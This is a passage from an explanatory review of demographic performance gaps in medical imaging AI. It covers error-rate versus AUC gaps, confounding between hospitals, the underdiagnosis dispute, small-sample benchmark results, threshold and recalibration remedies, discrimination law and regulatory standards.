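| Vaidya | Race | – | 3 of 6 |
| Daneshjou | Skin tone | 0 of 6 | 7 of 12 |
| Burlina | Skin tone | – | 5 of 6 |
| All | | 1 of 34 | 36 of 49 |

The only significant AUC gap was a difference of 1.4 points between men and women, and it was not significant under a stricter version of the test. The gaps in error rates were more robust. Many patients in the chest X-ray studies had several images, which makes a sample look larger than it is, but 16 of the 21 error-rate gaps in those studies remained after an adjustment for this.

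The totals exaggerate the contrast between AUC and error-rate gaps, because the two columns come largely from different studies. One CT study of age and sex supplied 20 of the 34 AUC comparisons, and only 12 of the 34 concerned race or skin tone. Only the Glocker and Daneshjou studies supplied both AUC and error-rate results. In those two studies, none of the 10 AUC gaps was significant, while 14 of the 20 error-rate gaps were, so the same pattern appears but rests on much less data.

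Studies can also miss real AUC gaps when groups are small. One skin model's 15-point AUC difference between skin tones was not statistically significant. Lotfinia and colleagues simulated studies in which one group's true AUC was 10 points lower. The standard test typically detected the gap in 71% of them and the stricter test in 37%.

The re-analysis also does not settle the AUC gaps of 3 to 16 points that Vaidya and colleagues found in slide models, because it could use only the models' sensitivities. The largest sensitivity gap was 29.5 points, for gliomas with the IDH1 mutation. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 13 points, because the smallest racial group had 15 such patients.

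### Comparing patients within one hospital

Lotfinia and colleagues also built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine pretrained networks with 13 findings such as pneumonia. Each model used one threshold for all patients, chosen to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set. Two of the hospitals that supplied images, one in Boston and one in Stanford, had recorded patients' race.

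| Patients compared | Models with a significant racial gap in AUC | Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate | Median gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals pooled | 40 | 117 | 21 points |
| Boston only | 0 | 107 | 12 points |
| Stanford only | 0 | 54 | 6 points |

Pooling the hospitals' data creates racial gaps because the hospitals treated different groups. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. If a model gives higher scores to one hospital's images, a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races in the pooled data.

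The disappearance of the AUC gaps is not conclusive, because each hospital alone has fewer patients, which makes real gaps harder to detect. In Boston, a gap had to reach about 8 points to be significant. The median gap there was 6 points, compared with the 4.6 that chance would have produced, so a modest real gap could remain. At Stanford, the median gap of 3.4 points was almost exactly what chance would produce. The smaller gaps in false positive rate are better evidence that hospitals matter, because having fewer patients would tend to make such gaps larger.

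The type of X-ray also affects the measured gap. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, and these take the image from the front instead of the back. According to figures that Lotfinia and colleagues collected, when Lotter set separate thresholds for the two views, the racial gap in sensitivity fell from 7.7 to 4.2 points in one model and from 7.5 to 5.4 in another. That part of the gap probably reflects how ill the patients were and how the hospital imaged them. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same view, 88 of their 117 models still had a significant racial gap in false positives.

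The racial mix of the pretraining images barely affected the gap in false positives. The median gap was 9.6 points for networks pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, 9.2 for the public networks, and 9.3 for a network with random weights and no pretraining. This doesn't rule out representation bias, because the final layer of every model was still trained on the hospitals' usual mix of patients.

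Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a racial gap should be examined first in terms of the threshold used for each group and hospital, and only then in terms of the model, though they did not test any method of changing thresholds. They also caution that a statistically significant gap does not show what caused it, and that a non-significant gap does not prove equality.

### Can a model with equal AUCs still cause harm?

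Equal AUCs don't ensure similar error rates across groups, because a model classifies patients at a single threshold, which may suit one group badly. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model in the same study detected 70% of positive images from White patients and 50% from Hispanic patients, with false positive rates of 28% and 13% respectively. For a dangerous disease, fewer false alarms among Hispanic patients usually wouldn't make up for the additional missed findings.

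Adjusting the threshold may not be enough even when the AUCs are equal, because the AUC averages over all possible thresholds. Suppose a model can operate at these points, and anywhere on a straight line between them:

| Group | False positive rate | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 0.75 |
| B | 40% | 90% | 0.75 |

If a clinic can tolerate false positives in only 10% of healthy patients, the model detects 60% of cases in group A but 22.5% in group B. No threshold gives group B the same result as group A, so the model would have to improve to close the gap.

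Equal AUCs can also be misleading if the labels are wrong, because a model that repeats doctors' mistakes can appear accurate, as in the earlier mislabelling example.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

A dispute that began in 2021 over chest X-ray models centres on labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured how often models reported "no finding" for patients who had an abnormality. The rate was higher in historically underserved groups, and they concluded that the models underdiagnosed those patients. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because in a re-analysis the rate in one image collection differed by 12.2 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex, and chance would have produced less than 4 points even after allowing for repeated images.

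In a 2022 critique, Bernhardt and colleagues dispute the cause, noting that the differences in prevalence described earlier can produce unequal error rates at a single threshold.

Their other main argument is that to call a wrong "no finding" result an underdiagnosis, researchers must assume that the test labels are correct in every group. The test and training images were random samples of the same collections, so if the test labels are correct, the training labels are too, and the models cannot have learned underdiagnosis from them. This is a strong objection to the claim that models inherited doctors' mistakes. It is weaker against other explanations, such as a model having too few examples from a group.

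The labels were also noisy. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 when checked against radiologists' own labels. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, partly avoided the labelling problem by using 666 X-rays that radiologists had labelled directly. They tested CheXzero, a foundation model that learns from pairs of X-rays and reports, and compared it with three other radiologists reading the same images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists overall, but it had larger gaps between groups in how often it missed disease. If one group's images were simply harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps.

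The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics make it appear. About 5% of the images in the full collection came from Black patients. If the 666-image test set had a similar share, it included roughly 36 images from Black patients, and fewer with any particular disease. The reported p-values are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which the statistical test used could not produce from 666 images. The calculation probably treated the 1,000 random resamples used for the error bars as if they were separate patients.

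The model also used one threshold for everyone. In the larger Boston collection, Yang and colleagues found that groups with more wrong "no finding" results had fewer healthy patients wrongly classed as ill. A shift in scores between groups would produce this pattern. Error rates do differ between groups, so the dispute is now about the cause, and nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from doctors' past mistakes.

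### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Laboratories use different stains, cutting methods and scanners, so tissue slides look different depending on which hospital prepared them. These differences can act as a proxy for race when the racial mix of patients varies between hospitals. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on a breast cancer model that picked up ethnicity, rather than tumour biology, from the staining at one hospital, which had more Black patients than the others in the study.

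Suppose one hospital supplies 100 patients, 60 of them Black, and other hospitals supply 900, 60 of them Black. A model that recognises only the first hospital's stain, and labels all that hospital's patients Black, would correctly identify 60 of the 120 Black patients and mislabel 40 of the 880 others. Its AUC for recognising race would be 0.73, although it had learned nothing about anyone's tissue.

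Now suppose the first hospital treats mostly advanced cancers. A model could learn to associate its stain with advanced disease, and would overestimate how advanced the hospital's early cancers were. Since most of the affected patients are Black, the error would look like a racial difference. The Cancer Genome Atlas gathered slides from many hospitals, so such signatures could have contributed to the gaps that Vaidya and colleagues found. Comparing races within each hospital would help show whether they did.

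Staining cannot explain everything that models detect, because models also recognised race from Mount Sinai's centrally stained slides.

Wang and colleagues tested whether chest X-ray models rely on racial information for diagnosis by rotating, stretching and warping the training images to disrupt such shortcuts. The models became worse at recognising race, and racial disparities in error rate fell by 5.45%. If that is a relative reduction, a 10-point gap would shrink to about 9.5 points. Either the shortcuts caused little of the racial gap, or the distortions left most of the shortcuts intact.

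### How many tumours lie behind a sensitivity of 0%?

A small sample can easily produce an alarming result, as happened in a benchmark from June 2026. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models designed to detect pancreatic tumours on CT scans. The benchmark contains 85,355 scans in six collections. In the racial comparison for one collection, from Stanford, eight of the 12 models detected no tumours in Black patients.

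The published percentages imply that almost certainly only two of the Black patients' scans showed a tumour. Every model's sensitivity for these patients was 0% or 50%, and the other results fit two scans with a tumour and 69 without. For example, one model had a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 52.2% and an F1 score of 5.6%. Those figures fit one tumour found, one missed and 33 false alarms among the 69 scans without a tumour, since 2 / (2 + 1 + 33) is 5.6%.

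A model that misses both of two tumours could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 0% to 84%. Sensitivity was not high in White patients either, ranging from 2% to 56% across the models. If each model were equally sensitive in Black patients, about five of the 12 would miss both tumours on average. Eight did, which is not many more, especially as all the models were tested on the same two scans.

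The benchmark includes two other American collections. The table shows results for MedNeXt, the best model overall, with tumour counts again inferred from the percentages.

| Collection | Tumours in Black patients | Found by MedNeXt | MedNeXt's sensitivity in White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| Northern California | 6 | 0 | 44% |
| East Coast | 20 | 11 | 43% |

The Northern California result hints at a real problem, because a model with 44% sensitivity would miss all six tumours only about 3% of the time. But on the East Coast, MedNeXt did better in Black patients (55%) than in White patients. Across the three collections, it found 11 of 28 tumours in Black patients (39%), which is close to its results in White patients. The margin of error is about 18 points, so there could still be a substantial gap in either direction.

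Chen and colleagues call the racial disparities "severe and systemic" and attribute them to unbalanced training data. Results from two tumours cannot support that conclusion, and the benchmark did not compare models trained on data with different racial mixes.

### The argument over biological explanations

Some researchers worry that ignoring ancestry leaves real errors in place, and the evidence on genetic variants supports this concern. Better access to clinics would not correct the HbA1c results of people with G6PD deficiency, or the reports that wrongly identified harmless variants as causes of heart disease. A developer who assumed that every racial gap was social would have no reason to look for either problem.

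Others counter that race is a poor measure of biology, and that calling a gap biological can stop researchers from looking for causes such as late referrals, old machines or bad labels. Most genetic variation lies within racial groups. In the small study by Davis and colleagues, few of the genes that differed between Black and White women's tumours also varied with measured ancestry.

Race-based corrections also misclassify individuals. For example, raising every Black man's HbA1c result would be wrong for the six in seven who carry no G6PD deficiency variant. A genetic or enzyme test avoids this error, so the two sides have little to disagree about in this case.

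The disagreement is harder to resolve when a difference is real but its cause is unknown, as with triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC). Suppose 30% of Black women with breast cancer have an undiscovered risk factor, and TNBC makes up 43% of cancers in those women and 10% in the rest, or 20% overall. A model that uses race would start from 20% for every Black patient, which is correct on average but too low for women with the factor and too high for the others. A model that ignores race might start from 11%, which is nearly right for most Black patients but far too low for those with the factor. The factor could be a gene, but it could equally be something social, such as a history of childbearing without breastfeeding, and the percentages would be the same in either case.

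An established biological difference explains a model's performance gap only if it changes the model's errors. Martin and colleagues showed such an effect directly for G6PD deficiency by comparing carriers with non-carriers among Black men. None of the imaging or pathology studies described here made the equivalent comparison between patients of the same race with different ancestry proportions.

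## What reduces errors when a model is moved to a new population?

The remedy depends on why the errors occur. If a disease is more common in the new population but looks the same, adjusting the model's probabilities or its threshold is often enough. If the disease looks different, developers need new examples of it. If doctors have diagnosed it differently, developers need better labels. Correcting a model at one hospital does not reliably make it fair at another, so each hospital has to test the model on its own patients.

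| Shift | Main remedy | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Recalibrate the model or move its threshold | An estimate of the new prevalence |
| Presentation | Train on the missing form of the disease | New images with reliable diagnoses |
| Labelling | Diagnose patients again by one standard | A random sample of patients, including those recorded as healthy |

### Recalibration and the choice of threshold

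Godau and colleagues combine the corrections for prevalence shift into a five-step procedure:

1. Estimate how common each type of disease is in the new population, for example from registries, and check that the disease causes the signs in the image.
2. Recalibrate the model on labelled cases from the original population, weighting each type by its new share divided by its old share. If triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) rises from 10% to 20% of breast cancers, each TNBC gets a weight of 2 and each other cancer 0.89.
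3. Decide how costly each kind of error is, and measure performance as the expected cost at the new prevalence.
4. For each patient, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.
5. Test the result on real patients from the new population.

Temperature scaling, a common shortcut in step 2, divides all the model's raw outputs by one number. This raises or lowers the model's confidence but cannot shift its predictions towards TNBC, so Godau and colleagues also add a constant for each type.

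Step 4 determines the threshold. If missing a TNBC is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag any tumour with a probability above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. That threshold applies in every population as long as the probabilities are right. When the TNBC share rises from 10% to 20%, a tumour with an old score of 6% gets a new probability of 13%, so the model now flags it. A hospital could instead leave the scores alone and lower the threshold to 4.7%, which has the same effect. Doing both would correct for the same shift twice.

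In 24 tasks with two possible diagnoses, recalibration reduced the error rate by an average of 25% in relative terms. It still worked when the researchers added small random errors to the prevalence estimates.

### New examples and new labels

Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for presentation shift except better data. The data must include the missing form of the disease. A thousand more mammograms from Black women would add few smooth, round TNBCs, because most TNBCs look irregular. Berg and colleagues used targeted collection when they retrained a program on TNBC ultrasound images, but they did not directly compare it with the old version on the same images.

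A model may recognise a subtype better, even on another continent, if it was trained on many examples of it. In *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), research teams trained models to outline tumours on breast MRI scans from 1,506 American patients, then tested them on patients in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. The best five teams' models were most accurate on triple-negative tumours, which made up a third of the training cases. But larger tumours were also easier to outline, so the number of examples may not be the reason.

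Developers sometimes generate artificial images when real ones are scarce. *FairGen* (2026) describes a generator that uses doctors' preferences to produce more realistic images for under-represented groups. In tests on three outside collections, its models remained competitive in accuracy but had mixed results on the fairness measures. Because a generator learns from existing images, developers cannot rely on it to produce a form of disease that those images lack.

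Correcting labelling shift requires diagnosing patients consistently across populations. For skin photographs, dermatologists could examine patients of every skin colour in person. For diabetes, a glucose test could replace HbA1c for people with G6PD deficiency. The relabelled sample must include patients recorded as healthy, because missed cases are among them. If relabelling all the data is too expensive, the test set should be relabelled first, because correct test labels are needed to tell whether any other remedy has worked.

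### One model, separate models, or ancestry as an input?

Training a separate model for each population preserves real differences that a single pooled model can average away, but each model then has fewer patients to learn from. The better choice depends on how large those differences are compared with the error from a smaller sample.

Suppose 40% of lumps with a certain appearance are cancer in a small group. A model trained on only 50 such lumps from that group would typically misjudge this share by about 7 percentage points. Adding 950 lumps from a larger group almost removes the random error but pulls the estimate towards the larger group's share:

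| Share that are cancer in the larger group | Typical error, separate model | Typical error, pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7 points | 5 points |
| 30% | 7 points | 10 points |

Pooling is better if the groups differ by 5 points, and separate models are better if they differ by 10. With 500 lumps from the small group, the separate model's error would fall to about 2 points, and it would usually be better in both cases.

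The few real comparisons of separate and pooled models are inconclusive. In Huti and colleagues' breast MRI study, models trained only on Black patients were about as accurate for them as pooled models. The reported advantage of the prostate cancer model for African American men was over standard risk calculators, not a pooled model. Separate models also serve people of mixed ancestry poorly, because those people may not fit any of the groups.

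One compromise is to give a pooled model ancestry as an input, so that it can learn most signs of disease from all patients and still use a different starting probability for each group. Jones and colleagues suggest considering this when a difference is real and the image does not reveal the group. The main drawbacks are that hospitals rarely have genetic ancestry data and that the input makes it easier for the model to learn errors in one group's labels.

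A more specific input than race is better when one is available. For example, G6PD status is more useful for interpreting HbA1c. Cancer subtype is useful for predicting a patient's outcome, but it can't help a model detect cancer on a mammogram, because doctors learn the subtype only after a biopsy.

Some training methods are instead designed to make one model work for everyone. FAIR-Path does this for tissue slides and PhyloFrame for gene activity. Both reduced performance gaps between groups in their developers' tests.

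### Should each group have its own threshold?

Group-specific thresholds are most justified when a model gives one group misleadingly low scores. In the earlier example of ten women, lowering every score by 0.2 cut sensitivity from 80% to 60%. Lowering the threshold for that group from 0.45 to 0.25 restores both sensitivity and specificity to 80%. This requires no retraining, which is why Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking thresholds first.

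The case for separate thresholds is much weaker when the probabilities are already correct for both groups. Suppose a clinic offers a biopsy to anyone with at least a 10% risk of cancer. One group has lower sensitivity because more of its cancers have faint signs, so the clinic lowers that group's threshold to 6%. Among 100 additional patients with an average risk of 8%, it would find 8 cancers and perform 92 unnecessary biopsies. Patients in the other group with the same risk would not be offered a biopsy. If an 8% risk justifies a biopsy in one group, it probably should in the other. Lowering the threshold for everyone would be more consistent, though it would cause more false alarms.

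Small groups also make thresholds unreliable. If a hospital uses 20 cancers to choose a threshold that detects 80% of them, the margin of error on that detection rate is about 18 percentage points.

Discrimination law makes race-based thresholds risky. US federal law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) defines disparate treatment as intentionally offering different services because of membership in a protected class. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy harms one group more. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause covers only disparate treatment, while some civil rights statutes cover both. A separate threshold for Black patients could raise a question of disparate treatment even if it is meant to help them, but a shared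 threshold that misses more cancers in Black patients could raise one of disparate impact.

Having a model infer race from the image might not avoid the legal problem. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) notes that explicitly changing scores by race is widely regarded as disparate treatment, and argues that using inferred race can count too. European law may also apply, since an EU directive prohibits discrimination on grounds of race and ethnic origin. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) explains that the EU test for direct discrimination depends on the grounds for a decision, whereas the American doctrine requires intention.

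American doctors may face legal risks. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, and a 2024 rule under it covers clinical algorithms. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models this rule as a cost to a doctor who follows a discriminatory algorithm and gives a patient from the disadvantaged group the wrong treatment.

Thresholds based on the cause of an error avoid some of these difficulties. In Lotter's study, for example, using separate thresholds for different X-ray views reduced the racial gap without using patients' race.

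### Why fairness at one hospital may not last at another

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether corrected models stay fair when they are moved to a new population. They used six training methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Some methods gave more weight to under-represented or badly served groups. Others penalised the model if its internal features revealed a patient's race, sex or age.

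Within the Boston data, several methods reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. But the fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups when identifying X-rays with no abnormal finding.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Overall accuracy carried over well, but fairness often did not. They examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic, such as race or age. In five of these, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

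Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. Across 42 comparisons, models whose features revealed the least about patients' groups tended to be fairer elsewhere than models with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston. The evidence is weaker than the published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests, because the calculation probably treated 1,000 random resamples as separate data. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race, so the results for race come only from moving models from Boston to Stanford.

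Later work casts doubt on removing group information as a general remedy. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that if a model's features have the same distribution in every group, it must flag the same share of each group. That causes errors whenever prevalence differs:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in prevalence

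For example, if TNBC makes up 20% of breast cancers in one group and 10% in another, a model that labels 15% of breast cancers in each group as TNBC will miss at least 5 TNBCs per 100 cancers in the first group and raise at least 5 false alarms per 100 in the second.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular records and two chest X-ray tasks, after artificially increasing the differences in prevalence. On one set of Dutch records, removing group information increased the gap in error rates from 5 to 31 percentage points and reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71.

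The X-ray results were less damaging. For fluid in the lungs, the gap in error rates between men and women fell from 10 to 5 points. But the gap in calibration rose from 1 to 10 points, and the features still partly revealed patients' sex. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier successes may have come from reducing group information without fully removing it. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that models whose features revealed less of this information tended to be fairer elsewhere.

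A gentler method makes features similar between groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This reduced the gap for fluid in the lungs to 2 points. However, it can hide real differences in severity or subtype. If one group's cancers are more advanced, the method pushes the model to represent them the same way as the other group's early cancers.

The amount of group information in a model is also a poor guide to its fairness. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting one foundation model to recognise eight findings. The version that revealed the least about race still had some of the largest gaps in AUC between groups, so developers have to test for gaps on each task. This result does not directly contradict Yang and colleagues, who measured error rates at a threshold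 rather than AUC.

Equal error rates across groups are not enough either, because a useless model can have them. In the second part of the MAMA-MIA Challenge, teams predicted from an MRI scan whether chemotherapy would eliminate a tumour. Accuracy and fairness each counted for half the score. The most accurate team was the only one to do significantly better than random guessing, but it came 13th because its error rates varied between groups. A fairness score should therefore count only for models that are accurate enough to be useful.

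Few studies test remedies in clinics. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 27 had tested their models at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. None had validated a remedy for unfairness on new patients in a study planned in advance. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports that Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the 2024 study, recommends testing any outside model on local patients and training a local one where there is enough data.

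### Finding badly served patients without predefined groups

Testing by race, sex and age can miss failures that affect other kinds of patients. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested an automatic way of finding such patients. They applied it to a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford:

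1. A general-purpose image network converts each X-ray into a list of features.
2. A clustering program groups X-rays that have similar features and similar scores from the heart model. It does not need diagnoses or patient characteristics.
3. Researchers measure the heart model's accuracy in each group, which does require diagnoses.
4. They compare each group with the available records to find out what its patients or images have in common.

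The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups the program found, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as race, age and X-ray view.

This contrast arises partly because the program uses the model's own scores to form groups. It can put high-scoring X-rays together, and sensitivity in such a group will be high almost by definition. In the group with 98% sensitivity, specificity was only 2%. AUC varied less, from 0.67 to 0.89 across the discovered groups.

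Many groups reflected the type of X-ray or the presence of medical devices, and race was rarely a defining feature. One group was mostly men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only about 10% of their enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a doctor should assess such patients without relying on the model. Other groups had no clear explanation.

Discovered groups can also guide retraining. One group on which the model performed poorly contained many patients with pacemakers. Training the model to do better on that group raised its average of sensitivity and specificity on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%, but the test had only 200 such images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

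For breast cancer, a similar program might group smooth, round TNBCs together even if nobody had recorded their subtype. But researchers would still need biopsy or follow-up results to discover that a model was missing these cancers.

### How many patients does a test need?

Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group, and a hospital wants to know whether its sensitivity falls to 85% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cancers needed in each group is:

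n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, about 136,000 women in each group must be screened to find 680 cancers per group. The last column of the table shows how many Black women a test of TNBC alone would need if TNBC makes up a fifth of their cancers.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers per group | Women screened per group | Black women screened, TNBC only |
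|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 136,000 | 680,000 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% to 70% | 60 | 12,000 | 60,000 |

The large Atlanta test by Brown-Mulry and colleagues came close to the number in the first row for both Black and White women. But that model's sensitivity was 73%, and results vary more when sensitivity is further from 100%, so detecting a five-point fall would take about 1,300 cancers per group.

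Hospitals can reduce the work by collecting mammograms from women already known to have had cancer, including those with interval cancers. False alarms are much easier to study because almost all screened women are cancer-free, and detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% takes about 680 such women per group.

Adjusting for other differences also increases the number of patients needed. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital with the same X-ray view, a racial gap in AUC typically had to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant.

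More images of the same patients do not replace additional patients. Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled race labels between patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When they counted every image as a separate patient, 52% of tests still found a significant gap in false positive rates, compared with the expected 5% when they accounted for repeated images.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

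In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that developers test AI medical devices on data representing the intended patients and report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the agency did not require external validation. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found public information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of FDA-cleared AI devices.

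The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to check training and test data for bias and to ensure that the data are sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended for. Other articles cover accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after a product is on the market. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

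STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published voluntary recommendations in December 2024. The project asks organisations that release datasets to describe which groups are included, how they recorded group membership and what is missing. It asks developers to identify groups at risk of worse results and report how well the model works for them.

None of the three requires a minimum number of cases per group. A developer can therefore report sensitivity by race even if one group's result comes from only two tumours, as in the Stanford pancreatic tumour comparison.
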